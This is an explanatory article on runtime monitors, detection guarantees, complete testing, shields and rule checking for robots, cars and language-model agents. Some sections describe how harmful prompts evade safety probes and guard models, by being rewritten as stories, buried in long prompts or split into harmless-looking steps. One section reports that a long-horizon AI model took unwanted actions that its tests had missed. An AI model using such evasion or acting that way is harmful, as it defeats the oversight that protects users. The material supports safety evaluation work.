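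For example, suppose a robot arm's safe loads, in whole kilograms, are either all loads up to some limit or, unrealistically, all loads without limit. An opponent keeps showing the learner a safe load of 1 kilogram. The learner must eventually name "up to 1 kilogram", because that may be the truth. The opponent then shows 2 kilograms until the learner names "up to 2 kilograms", then 3, and so on. Every load eventually appears, so the true answer is "no limit", but the learner never stops changing its answer. If the examples also included labelled unsafe loads, the learner could succeed by naming "no limit" until an unsafe load appeared.

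In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to language models' false statements. Their detector must decide whether a model ever produces a statement outside the set of true ones. They prove that a detector learning only from true statements can eventually decide this if and only if a learner could identify the true set in Gold's sense, which is impossible for most collections of candidate sets. If the detector also learns from labelled false statements, detection becomes possible for every collection whose candidate sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

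If safe states take the place of true statements, the negative result means that no general method can determine from safe examples alone whether a system ever leaves the safe states. That question matters to someone deciding whether to approve the system. A runtime monitor only has to judge one state at a time, and the theorem does not rule out doing that correctly. For example, a monitor could accept only the states in its recordings and keep adding new safe ones. Under Gold's assumptions, every safe state eventually appears and no unsafe one does, so the monitor's verdict on any given state would eventually be right. But it would raise a false alarm in every safe state it had not yet recorded, and recording them all could take longer than the system's lifetime.

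The negative result also depends on which sets are candidates. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. The learner can guess the set of all multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, and this guess is correct once the smallest member of the true set appears. Detection is possible for this collection by Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem, although they give it as an example where detection is impossible. The right assumption about the structure of the safe set can therefore make up for a lack of recorded accidents.

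The positive result assumes that every possible example eventually appears with a correct label, so it does not show that a few recorded accidents are enough. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third category, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

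Gold's learner has unlimited time, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) studies when a detector can, with high probability, reach a small error from a finite number of examples. It gives a necessary condition for learning, proves that detection is impossible in some settings, and gives exact conditions for success in some practical ones. The formula Walkinshaw used for software tests offers the same kind of guarantee, but only for cases from the same source as the tests. Unfamiliar inputs come from a source the detector has never sampled. If that source produced only values in a box's empty corners, the box monitor would miss them all.

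Impossibility theorems of this kind show that no guarantee can cover every source their assumptions allow. A detector may still work on the unfamiliar inputs it meets, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) write in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection works reasonably well in practice. They also show that several negative results become positive if learnability is "non-uniform", which in learning theory generally means that the number of examples needed can differ from case to case. Developers might then know that enough recordings would solve their problem without knowing how many to collect.

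### Responding to an alarm

Stocco and Calzana assume that a false alarm can annoy a driver but is not dangerous. This is true of the mower, which can stop anywhere on the lawn, though its owner then has to walk out to it. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a landing aircraft cannot stop in the air.

Suppose a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing if it drives on through an unfamiliar scene, and a 1 in 100 chance if it makes an emergency stop. Stopping at every unfamiliar scene would multiply the risk by ten. If slowing down and pulling over carried a risk of only 1 in 5,000, responding to the same alarm that way would cut the risk to a fifth. A novelty monitor doesn't estimate these risks, so its developers have to find out how dangerous it is to drive on and how dangerous each alternative is.

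False alarms on a landing aircraft can be dangerous too. Dario and colleagues combined the novelty and box monitors with a third, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. Together, the three caught 48% of the network's errors on the uncorrupted images, but they also rejected good results in 31% of all images. If one image is rejected, the aircraft might be able to use its last known position. After a long series of rejections, the pilots would have to land by other means or abandon the approach. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical systems.

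A system can respond to an unfamiliar state in ways other than stopping. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes Black-Box Simplex, which passes control from an advanced controller to a backup under a stated safety condition, and FORTRESS, which combines reasoning about unfamiliar situations with planning a fallback. In-distribution barrier functions act earlier by filtering the system's actions when it is close to states that its data do not cover. The survey treats the evaluation of detection and intervention separately, because a correct alarm does not prevent harm if the response fails.

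An unfamiliar state can also make the fallback fail. If mower B is 75 centimetres from the pond on frozen grass, an alarm that applies the brakes will not keep it out of the water, because the tyres slide. But a novelty monitor that can sense frost raises the alarm as soon as the mower reaches frozen grass. That may happen at the far end of the garden, where the mower can slide to a stop without reaching the pond.

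After the immediate response, the developers have to decide whether to change the monitor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that an alarm can trigger retraining of both the system and its monitor, and a revision of the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, proposes having people inspect failures and adapting the monitor to their feedback.

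Approving a harmless but unfamiliar input can make a box-based monitor accept much more than that input. In the two-neuron example, suppose a person approves an input with the values (0.30, 0.30). Stretching the existing box to include it makes the box 7.5 times as large, and nearly all of the added area is empty. The monitor will then raise no alarm for any input that the network assigns to this class and whose values fall in that area, even if the input is unsafe. Giving the approved example its own small box would avoid this, but the monitor would still raise false alarms for similar harmless inputs just outside that box.

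## When a measured detection rate stops holding

The developers of a novelty monitor can control how many false alarms it raises on familiar data, but they can't limit how many dangers it misses using safe runs alone. With recorded accidents, they can set that limit using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that needs few examples. The limit holds as long as future dangers come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

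### A limit from 99 accidents

Suppose the mower's monitor gives every approach to the pond a danger score. The makers have 99 recorded accidents that they did not use to build the monitor. They set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among the 99, so the monitor will miss a new accident only if that accident scores lower than all 99.

If the new accident comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to have the lowest score of the 100. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 1 in 100. With *m* unsafe examples,

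P(miss) ≤ 1/(*m* + 1).

Makers who can accept more misses can set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, which gives a miss-rate limit of *k*/(*m* + 1). With *m* = 99 examples, the fifth-lowest score gives a limit of 5%.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove a version of this limit and test it on recorded driving from Boston and Singapore. They counted a situation as unsafe if another road user came too close to the car. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples, misses stayed within the limit, and the system raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. In a test on a robot arm that picks up objects, they allowed the monitor to miss 5% of failed grasps. It missed 5% and raised false alarms for 11% of successful grasps. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes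 a warning system that learns from errors people point out and has the same kind of guarantee.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the robot arm's danger scores with random numbers. The limit on misses still held, but the monitor raised the alarm for at least 90% of the successful grasps. A poor score therefore leads to false alarms rather than extra misses. Having too few examples also leads to false alarms. To guarantee a 1% limit on misses from 30 examples, any rule that uses only the order of the scores must raise the alarm in at least 69% of safe situations.

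SMARLA caught all 99 violations in its Cart-Pole test, which by the rule of three showed only that its miss rate was below about 3%. This is consistent with the 1% limit, which is an average over all the sets of 99 accidents that the developers might have recorded. If the accidents are independent, about 37% of those sets lead to a threshold with a true miss rate above 1%, and about 5% lead to a threshold with a true miss rate above 3%.

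The limit also applies to each new danger separately, so several misses may still occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to a driver who will face at most one collision but may worry a company with a large fleet.

### Accidents from the same source

The limit assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the *m* + 1 examples is equally likely. An accident of a kind the makers have never seen does not necessarily violate this assumption. For the mower with 200 equally rare dangers, the next accident after the first 99 has about a 61% chance of being a new kind, yet the 1% limit holds. The recorded accidents came from the same 200 dangers, so the threshold already reflects how low such accidents can score.

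Winter does violate the assumption. If the danger score depends on wheel slip, a mower that slides on frozen grass only when it brakes at the water's edge has a low score until it is too late to stop. The 99 summer accidents could not have included one like this. If a share *s* of future accidents are of a kind that the monitor always misses, and the rest come from the old source, the limit rises to

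*s* + (1 − *s*)/(*m* + 1).

With 99 examples and *s* = 20%, that is 20.8%. The makers can't calculate it from their summer recordings, which contain no information about *s*.

The threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, so the proportion of safe runs in the recordings makes no difference. Makers can collect extra accidents without invalidating the limit, as long as they collect each kind in proportion to how often it occurs in use. A search like STARLA's probably won't keep those proportions, because it finds some kinds of failure more easily than others.

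Luo and colleagues call exchangeability a strong assumption. Their driving tests could not have revealed a violation, because they shuffled all the examples together before splitting them into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing. They leave changing conditions to future work, along with guarantees that hold separately in rain and in dry weather. They recommend collecting new data after a change, which they consider practical because about 50 unsafe examples are enough. If the mower began working in frost, it would need data from about 50 new accidents in those conditions.

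### A better driver with the same monitor

A change in the system itself can also change the source of its dangers. This undermines a tempting shortcut for estimating how often a monitored car will crash:

crash rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − detection rate).

If the car gets into danger once in 1,000 hours and the monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes, the car should crash once in 100,000 hours. Measuring the rate of dangerous situations and the monitor's detection rate separately takes much less testing than waiting for crashes. A developer who improves the driving software might then update only the rate of dangerous situations and keep the old detection rate.

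Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether the old rate still holds. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. They wrote the monitor by hand and never changed it. It used a laser sensor to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if the car was about to hit one.

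Terrosi and colleagues created 2,400 scenarios by combining 150 trips through a simulated town with four levels of traffic, and running four random variations of each combination. Each of the five controllers first drove every scenario without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. They then repeated each run with the monitor, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. The table gives crashes per 100 kilometres and the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

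| Training stage | Default traffic: alone | Prevented | With monitor | Twice the vehicles: alone | Prevented | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 76% | 22.8 | 96 | 71% | 27.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 76% | 12.0 | 69 | 75% | 17.3 |
| 3 | 66 | 69% | 20.5 | 76 | 71% | 22.0 |
| 4 | 54 | 72% | 15.1 | 79 | 73% | 21.3 |
| 5 | 29 | 57% | 12.5 | 51 | 60% | 20.4 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the detection rate in default traffic fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The controller alone had 21 fewer crashes per 100 kilometres, but the monitor also prevented about 21 fewer. On balance, the extra training removed only crashes that the monitor would have prevented.

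With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 controller had 26% fewer crashes than the stage 2 controller when each drove alone, but 18% more when each had the monitor. The monitored car also did worse at stage 5 with twice as many pedestrians, and with twice as many of both. In default traffic, the difference between 12.0 and 12.5 is small enough to come from rounding. A developer who kept using the stage 2 detection rate would have underestimated the stage 5 crash rate by 39%, averaged over the four traffic levels.

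The detection rate fell although the monitor stayed the same, because a detection rate is an average over kinds of danger:

detection rate = Σ (share of dangers of kind *k*) × (chance of catching kind *k*).

Training changed the shares, and they can also change when the mower's makers repair the faults they find in testing. This is especially likely if hazards have a heavy tail and the remaining ones are rare kinds on which nobody has tried the monitor.

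Terrosi and colleagues warn against generalising from their figures. Their car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product could, which let them count many crashes. They write that the experiment doesn't show how common such reversals are in real vehicles, only that a safety argument can't assume they are rare or impossible. They also took all five controllers from a single course of training and give no margins of error. The detection rate did not fall steadily from stage to stage. A single clear case is still enough to support their recommendation that developers test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned controller.

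### Classifiers for language models

Many companies screen prompts with a classifier to check whether users are asking a language model for help with cyberattacks or other harm. The classifier can stay the same while users send prompts unlike its training data.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal values as it processes a prompt, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some test prompts were short, some were very long and buried the request in computer code, and some were requests that a language model had rewritten as stories. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each probe missed.

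| Probe | Long prompts in training? | Short | Long | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over the prompt | No | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Weighted average over the prompt | Yes | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring short passage | No | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

Tests on short prompts alone would have led a developer to expect the probe in the top row to miss one harmful request in ten, but it missed almost nine in ten in long prompts. The probe averages over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage has little effect when the prompt is very long. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed this, at 22 times the training cost. Scoring short passages separately was nearly as effective without any long examples. This design relies instead on the assumption that a harmful request stands out within a short passage. Neither solution helped much with requests rewritten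 as stories, which were absent from the training data of all three probes.

Ordinary test methods can miss such weaknesses. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 public collections of malicious and harmless prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, a probe scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. Fomin then left each collection out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, and the figure fell to 91.2%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

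One cause was that a probe could succeed by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Some collections contain only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, such as ordinary office emails, so a prompt's style can reveal whether it is malicious. A separate classifier identified the right collection 96.6% of the time. Shuffling all the collections together makes the training and test prompts exchangeable, as it did for the driving data of Luo and colleagues, so the test doesn't measure how the probe performs on prompts from other collections. Fomin tried several standard corrections, but none closed the gap.

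Guard models, language models trained to act as safety classifiers, can have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten of them on published and newly written prompts. The model with the best overall score fell from 91.0% correct on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while another lost only 6.5 percentage points. There were only 145 new prompts. Many of them disguised a harmful request as business or research, so the drop reflects their difficulty as well as their novelty.

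*AgentHazard* (2026) tests guard models on harmful computer tasks split into steps that each look harmless. Even when given all the steps, the best guard model detected only 27% of the tasks. Three sizes of another model detected between 15% and 17%, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper suggests that training data, rather than size, limits these models.

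At a fixed false alarm rate, a classifier's detection rate can fall sharply when only the harmless cases change, though this doesn't happen to every classifier. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports results for two guard models, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, with false alarms fixed at 1%. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of harmful prompts in every combination of harmful and harmless sources. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones. Keeping its false alarms at 1% on the harder prompts required a higher threshold, and more of the harmful prompts fell below it.

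### Learning from operation

Developers can add a new danger to the training data once it has occurred. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) automates this for a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid 1,024 others. One neural network flies the drone. Another computes a certificate, a number for each state that is supposed to prove the drone is safe. The number must be zero or higher at the start and negative in every unsafe state, and it must never fall from zero or higher to below zero as the drone flies. If these conditions held in every state, the drone could never reach an unsafe one.

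Yu and colleagues treat the drone's dynamics as unknown, so they can't check every state. Their monitor checks only the states the drone visits and flags any that are unsafe or break a condition of the certificate. They then retrain both networks on the flagged states.

Before the repair, the drone spent 6.0% of its time in unsafe states. After 1,000 monitored flights and retraining with the certificate method, this fell to 0.9%. Retraining on unsafe states alone lowered it only to 3.4%, even though that method flagged more states (878, compared with 548 for the certificate method). The certificate probably helped because its conditions can fail before a collision, so the new training data included states leading up to danger.

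The method does not guarantee that a repaired drone is safer than the original, although Yu and colleagues never saw one get worse. They recommend it for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time, and developers must specify in advance which states are unsafe. Retraining also produces a new controller, so if the drone had a separate safety monitor, developers would have to measure the monitor's detection rate again, for the reason Terrosi and colleagues demonstrate.

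The new training data comes only from monitored flights in which the drone gets into trouble or comes close to it. Developers can create such flights in a simulator, but only for dangers that the simulator includes.

A large fleet shortens the wait for real examples. If a danger occurs once in 20,000 mowing sessions, a thousand mowers that each run once a day will meet it about every 20 days. But the makers need 99 examples to set a 1% limit on misses of that danger alone, and collecting them would take almost five and a half years.

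A few examples may be enough to train a useful classifier, even if they can't support such a limit. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results for probes trained on very few examples of what they had to detect and many normal ones. The task was to detect spam, a simple concept for a modern language model, and the paper cautions that success there does not guarantee detection of new and complex misbehaviour. The researchers also had a language model generate more spam for training, but some of its examples were very similar. Simulated dangers can therefore add examples without adding much variety.

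An active monitor makes it harder to learn from operation. If it stops a run before the pond, the run doesn't show whether an accident would have happened, so a correct alarm looks the same as a false one. The accidents that still happen are mostly ones the monitor missed, so the makers can't treat them as a fair sample of all dangers. Terrosi and colleagues avoided this by first running every scenario in a simulator without the monitor, which the makers can't do in a customer's garden.

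OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a language model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

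OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. The company judged the remaining misses low in severity and restored limited access. The account gives no detection rate, and the replay covered only situations in which the model had already misbehaved. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and concludes that developers should start with limited access, watch the model closely and be ready to pause it again.

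## Exhaustive testing, proof and written safety rules

Some machines, unlike a language model, are simple enough to test completely. The warehouse robot has only 200 states. If its makers test all of them, the monitor can be a list of verdicts, one for each state.

This works only if the same state always leads to the same outcome. If the outcome is partly random, the makers must test each state many times. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a collision to show that the risk in one state is below 1%, or up to 60,000 runs for the whole list. The list must also include everything that affects the outcome. If stopping distance depends on tyre wear, the 200 tests apply only to robots whose tyres are as worn as the test robot's.

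### Three tests for a turnstile

A machine with memory is harder to test, because its response depends on earlier inputs as well as the latest one. A turnstile, for example, opens only if someone has paid. People can insert coins and push the bar in endlessly many orders, so nobody can try them all, but a few tests can show how the turnstile will respond to every one.

Computer scientists describe such a device as a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them in response to inputs. The tester has a specification, which is a diagram of the correct machine, and a real device whose inside is hidden. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, explain a method for comparing the two that goes back to Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978):

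1. For each state in the specification, find a sequence of inputs that leads to it.
2. Find inputs that produce different outputs in different states, so that the tester can tell the states apart.
3. For each state and each input, reset the device, bring it to that state and apply the input. Then use the inputs from step 2 to check that the device has moved to the right state.

Suppose the turnstile starts locked, and a push on the locked bar does nothing. A coin unlocks it, and a second coin has no further effect. A push on the unlocked bar lets one person through and locks it again. A push tells the two states apart, and the method gives three tests:

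| Inputs after a reset | Correct result of the pushes | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Push, push | Stays shut, stays shut | Pushing a locked bar leaves it locked |
| Coin, coin, push | Opens | A second coin leaves it unlocked |
| Coin, push, push | Opens, stays shut | A coin unlocks it, and one person passing locks it |

These tests are enough if the device has at most two states. The bar stays shut after a reset and opens after a coin, so the device must have exactly two. The tests show which state each input leads to from each of them. After eight inputs, the tester can therefore predict the response to a million coins and pushes in any order.

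A faulty turnstile with a third state can pass all three tests. Suppose it remembers the second coin and lets two people through. The tests never include two pushes after two coins, so they miss the fault. The method needs six tests to rule out every faulty device with up to three states. With *k* extra states it needs 3 × 2ᵏ tests, which is more than three million for 20 extra states. More generally, according to Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, *k* extra states multiply the length of the test by *d*ᵏ, where *d* is the number of possible inputs.

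If the number of states has no limit, no finite set of tests is enough. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty device can behave correctly for *N* inputs and go wrong afterwards. Its test record would match that of a correct device, as with the two mowers in summer.

Lee and Yannakakis also assume, among other things, that the device does not change during testing. If the device also has a reliable reset and no more states than the specification, the total length of the tests grows roughly as *pn*³, where *p* is the number of inputs and *n* the number of states. In this field, *complete* always means complete for a stated set of possible devices. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the guarantee to a wider class of machines, but it also starts by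 stating which faulty machines are possible.

Testers who care only about safety may need fewer tests. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an example with three states in which four tests are enough to determine whether a device meets one requirement, assuming that the device also has three states. The device meets the requirement and passes all four tests, but a fifth test shows that it differs from the specification in another respect.

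### A combination lock

A limit on the number of states can make complete testing possible in principle, but not necessarily practical. Edward Moore, who introduced this field's basic framework in 1956, used combination locks to show why.

A device that receives a string of zeros and ones might become unsafe only after one particular sequence of 30 digits. It would have 31 states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from 0 to 30, and a wrong digit would send it back to the start. There are 2³⁰ sequences of that length, so a random run of 30 digits would reach the unsafe state about once in 1.07 billion tries. A million random runs would have less than one chance in a thousand of reaching it, so a monitor trained on those runs would almost certainly have no example of the unsafe state.

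A tester who knows the device is this kind of lock but doesn't know the combination may have to try every sequence. At a thousand sequences a second, trying them all takes 12 days. A lock with 60 digits has only 61 states, but testing it this way takes more than 36 million years.

Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers can usually justify a small limit when they cannot see inside the device. Each extra yes-or-no value in its memory can double the number of states. Five such values could give the turnstile 64 states instead of two, and the method would then require about 14 billion billion tests.

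They propose assuming instead that every state of the device is within *k* inputs of a state that the tester reaches by one of the specification's standard sequences. In their example, the specification of a server for internet connections has 55 states and 13 inputs. With *k* = 2, the assumption allows faulty versions with up to 9,309 states. Vaandrager and Melse prove that two established families of test methods, one of which includes the method of Vasilevskii and Chow, are complete under this assumption, so testers who already use these methods get a much stronger guarantee from the same tests.

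The choice of method still matters. Another method produces five tests for a turnstile, which are complete for devices with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty five-state device that passes all five tests but goes wrong after coin, push, coin, push. All its states are within one input of the standard sequences, so tests complete under Vaandrager and Melse's assumption for *k* = 1 would have caught it.

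The combination lock does not satisfy the assumption unless *k* is very large, because its unsafe state is 30 inputs from the start. The number of tests grows exponentially with *k*, so the new approach excludes deep locks instead of testing them. The assumption may be reasonable for programming mistakes, if most of them appear soon after a familiar situation, but it is a poor one for a back door that somebody hid on purpose.

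### Programs in general

In 1976, William Howden proved that no general procedure can produce a reliable set of tests for every program. He called a set reliable if any program that passes it is correct for all inputs. Every program has such a set, because one input that exposes an error is enough if the program is wrong, and any test will do if it is correct. The difficulty is finding the set without already knowing whether the program is correct.

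The halting problem shows why this is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose somebody had a procedure for finding reliable tests. To find out whether a program *M* ever stops, they could write a second program that takes a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The specification for this second program is that it always outputs 0.

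The procedure would supply a finite list of values of *n*. If the second program output 0 for all of them, it would be correct for every *n*, so *M* would never stop. If it output 1 for any of them, *M* would stop. A finite number of tests would therefore determine whether *M* stops, which Turing showed no procedure can always do.

Engineers can still find reliable tests for a particular program, as in the turnstile example, but they need to know something about the program, such as a limit on its memory.

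### Proof from a model

Engineers can also reason about states they have never tested. Suppose a delivery cart drives towards a wall. At each step its controller raises the speed by one, keeps it the same or lowers it by one, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed in metres. (The cart is another invented example.) From speed *v*, the cart needs

(*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2

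metres to stop. A state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. Braking from a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state, because it uses up exactly the distance by which the requirement falls. If the cart starts in a recoverable state and its controller never makes a move that leaves the recoverable states, the cart will never hit the wall. The proof covers every speed and distance, including those the makers have never tried.

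The proof depends on how well the cart brakes. Suppose that on a wet floor the brakes take two steps, instead of one, to lower the speed by one, and that the speed falls on the second step. The cart then needs *v*² metres:

| Speed | Metres needed on a dry floor | Metres needed on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |

The proof for a dry floor shows that a cart moving at speed 3, five metres from the wall, can stop in time. On a wet floor it will crash. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes stronger braking than a wet floor allows.

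Yannakakis separates two things that engineers have to establish. Model checking, an automatic form of proof, shows whether a model meets a safety requirement, and conformance testing shows whether the real system matches the model. Black box checking, which he developed with Peled and Vardi, combines the two methods. A learning program builds a model from experiments on the system, and a model checker looks for a way the model could violate the requirement. If it finds one, the engineers try it on the real system. Either the violation happens, or the model is wrong and the learning program revises it. If the model checker finds no violation, conformance tests compare the model with the system, and any difference leads to another revision.

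A clean result from this procedure still depends on the conformance tests, and therefore on a limit on the number of states. But the proof reduces the number of tests needed, as a good grouping did for the warehouse robot. The cart's makers only need to check that braking lowers the speed by one at every step, on each kind of floor where the cart will run.

### Shields

A shield applies this reasoning while the system is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) constructs one automatically from a safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The shield can either give a learning agent a list of safe actions at each step, or check the action the agent chooses and replace it only if it would violate the requirement.

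A program finds the safe actions by working backwards from the unsafe states. At speed 4 and two metres from the wall, the cart will crash whatever it does, because even braking moves it three metres. The program removes that state. At speed 4 and three metres, braking brings the cart to the wall at speed 3, and it crashes on the next step, so the program removes that state too. It continues until every remaining state has at least one action that leads to a remaining state. For the cart, these are exactly the recoverable states.

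Suppose the cart is at speed 3, seven metres from the wall. If it sped up to speed 4, it would have three metres left but need six to stop. If it kept its speed, it would have four metres left and need three. The shield therefore lets the agent keep its speed or brake but blocks it from speeding up, even if no test run has ever ended in a crash.

This shield would fail on a wet floor. At speed 3 the cart needs nine metres to stop, so it is already too close. The shield would let it continue at the same speed for another step and force it to brake only later. Always using the wet-floor distances would be safe on both floors, but the cart would have to approach every wall more slowly.

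### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who have a safe but slow controller can use it as a backup for a better one they cannot verify. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system, a simpler baseline controller takes over when the system is in danger, and a decision module switches between them. For the cart, the baseline controller could just apply the brakes.

The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to ensure this. Engineers work out the recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. They then subtract a margin for how far the system could move in one time step at its fastest rate of change. The decision module switches as soon as the system enters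 this margin.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. One way to certify such systems is to focus most of the proof on the backup, the monitor and the switching rule, so that the advanced controller needs much less.

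In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need to prove the baseline controller safe in advance. Their decision module checks planned commands during operation. They prove that this architecture is safe and use it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the aircraft's neural-network controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

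A check during operation still has to predict what the commands will do. If it bases that prediction on the dry-floor distances, it will approve a plan that ends in a crash on a wet floor. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the related point that a safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable states.

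### Rules for language-model agents

Equations are much harder to write for an agent that uses a language model to handle email, files and payments, but its developers can still write rules that forbid particular actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for such rules.

Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a bank transfer, and the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member. If the condition is true, the agent must ask the user before sending the money. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or have the language model re-examine its plan.

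The rule needs no record of past payments to strangers, so it works the first time an agent tries to make one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec's checks took milliseconds. They prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, every hazardous action in ten categories of household task, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios.

These results depend on how well the rules fit the hazards. The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the household robots missed 29% of hazardous actions, though 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. The model's driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. In Wang and Sun's later tests on household robots, about a fifth of runs became unsafe even with AgentSpec, although the tasks and rules may have differed from the original tests.

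The bank rule can fail because the developers defined the hazard too narrowly. If the agent buys a gift card for the stranger, no transfer takes place, so nothing triggers the rule. The rule can also fail because it relies on bad data. If the list of family members contains an outdated account number, the check approves a payment to whoever now owns the account. Finally, the developers may have misjudged the effect of asking the user to confirm. If the user confirms every request without reading it, the rule works as written and the money still goes to the wrong person.

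### A fatal crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

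About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had written a rule that delayed emergency braking for one second, because they were worried about false alarms. The car travelled more than 15 metres in that second, and by then braking could not have prevented the crash. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system installed by the car's manufacturer, Volvo. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

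The crash combined an omitted hazard, unstable sensing and a wrong prediction of movement. More test runs might have exposed all three, but it was already common knowledge that people cross roads outside crosswalks. A rule that compared braking distance with the distance to any obstacle, like the one for the industrial robot platform, would not have depended on whether the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or a bicycle. But it would also have stopped the car for many harmless objects, and Uber's engineers had introduced the delay to avoid unnecessary braking.

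### Checking the assumptions

Each of these methods replaces missing observations with an assumption that engineers can examine:

| Method | Assumption | Ways to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every state | The list of states includes everything that affects the outcome | Repeat some tests while varying what the list omits, such as tyre wear |
| Complete test suite | The device has a limited number of states, or its extra states are close to familiar ones | Inspect the design and its memory, and read out the internal state during tests |
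| Proof from a model | The model matches the system | Compare its predictions with measurements, especially in new conditions |
| Shield or Simplex | The model is right about movement, and the sensors report the true state | Test the brakes on different surfaces, and compare independent sensors |
| Written rules for an agent | The rules cover the serious hazards, and their conditions use correct data | Study accidents, and have people try to cause the same harm by other means |

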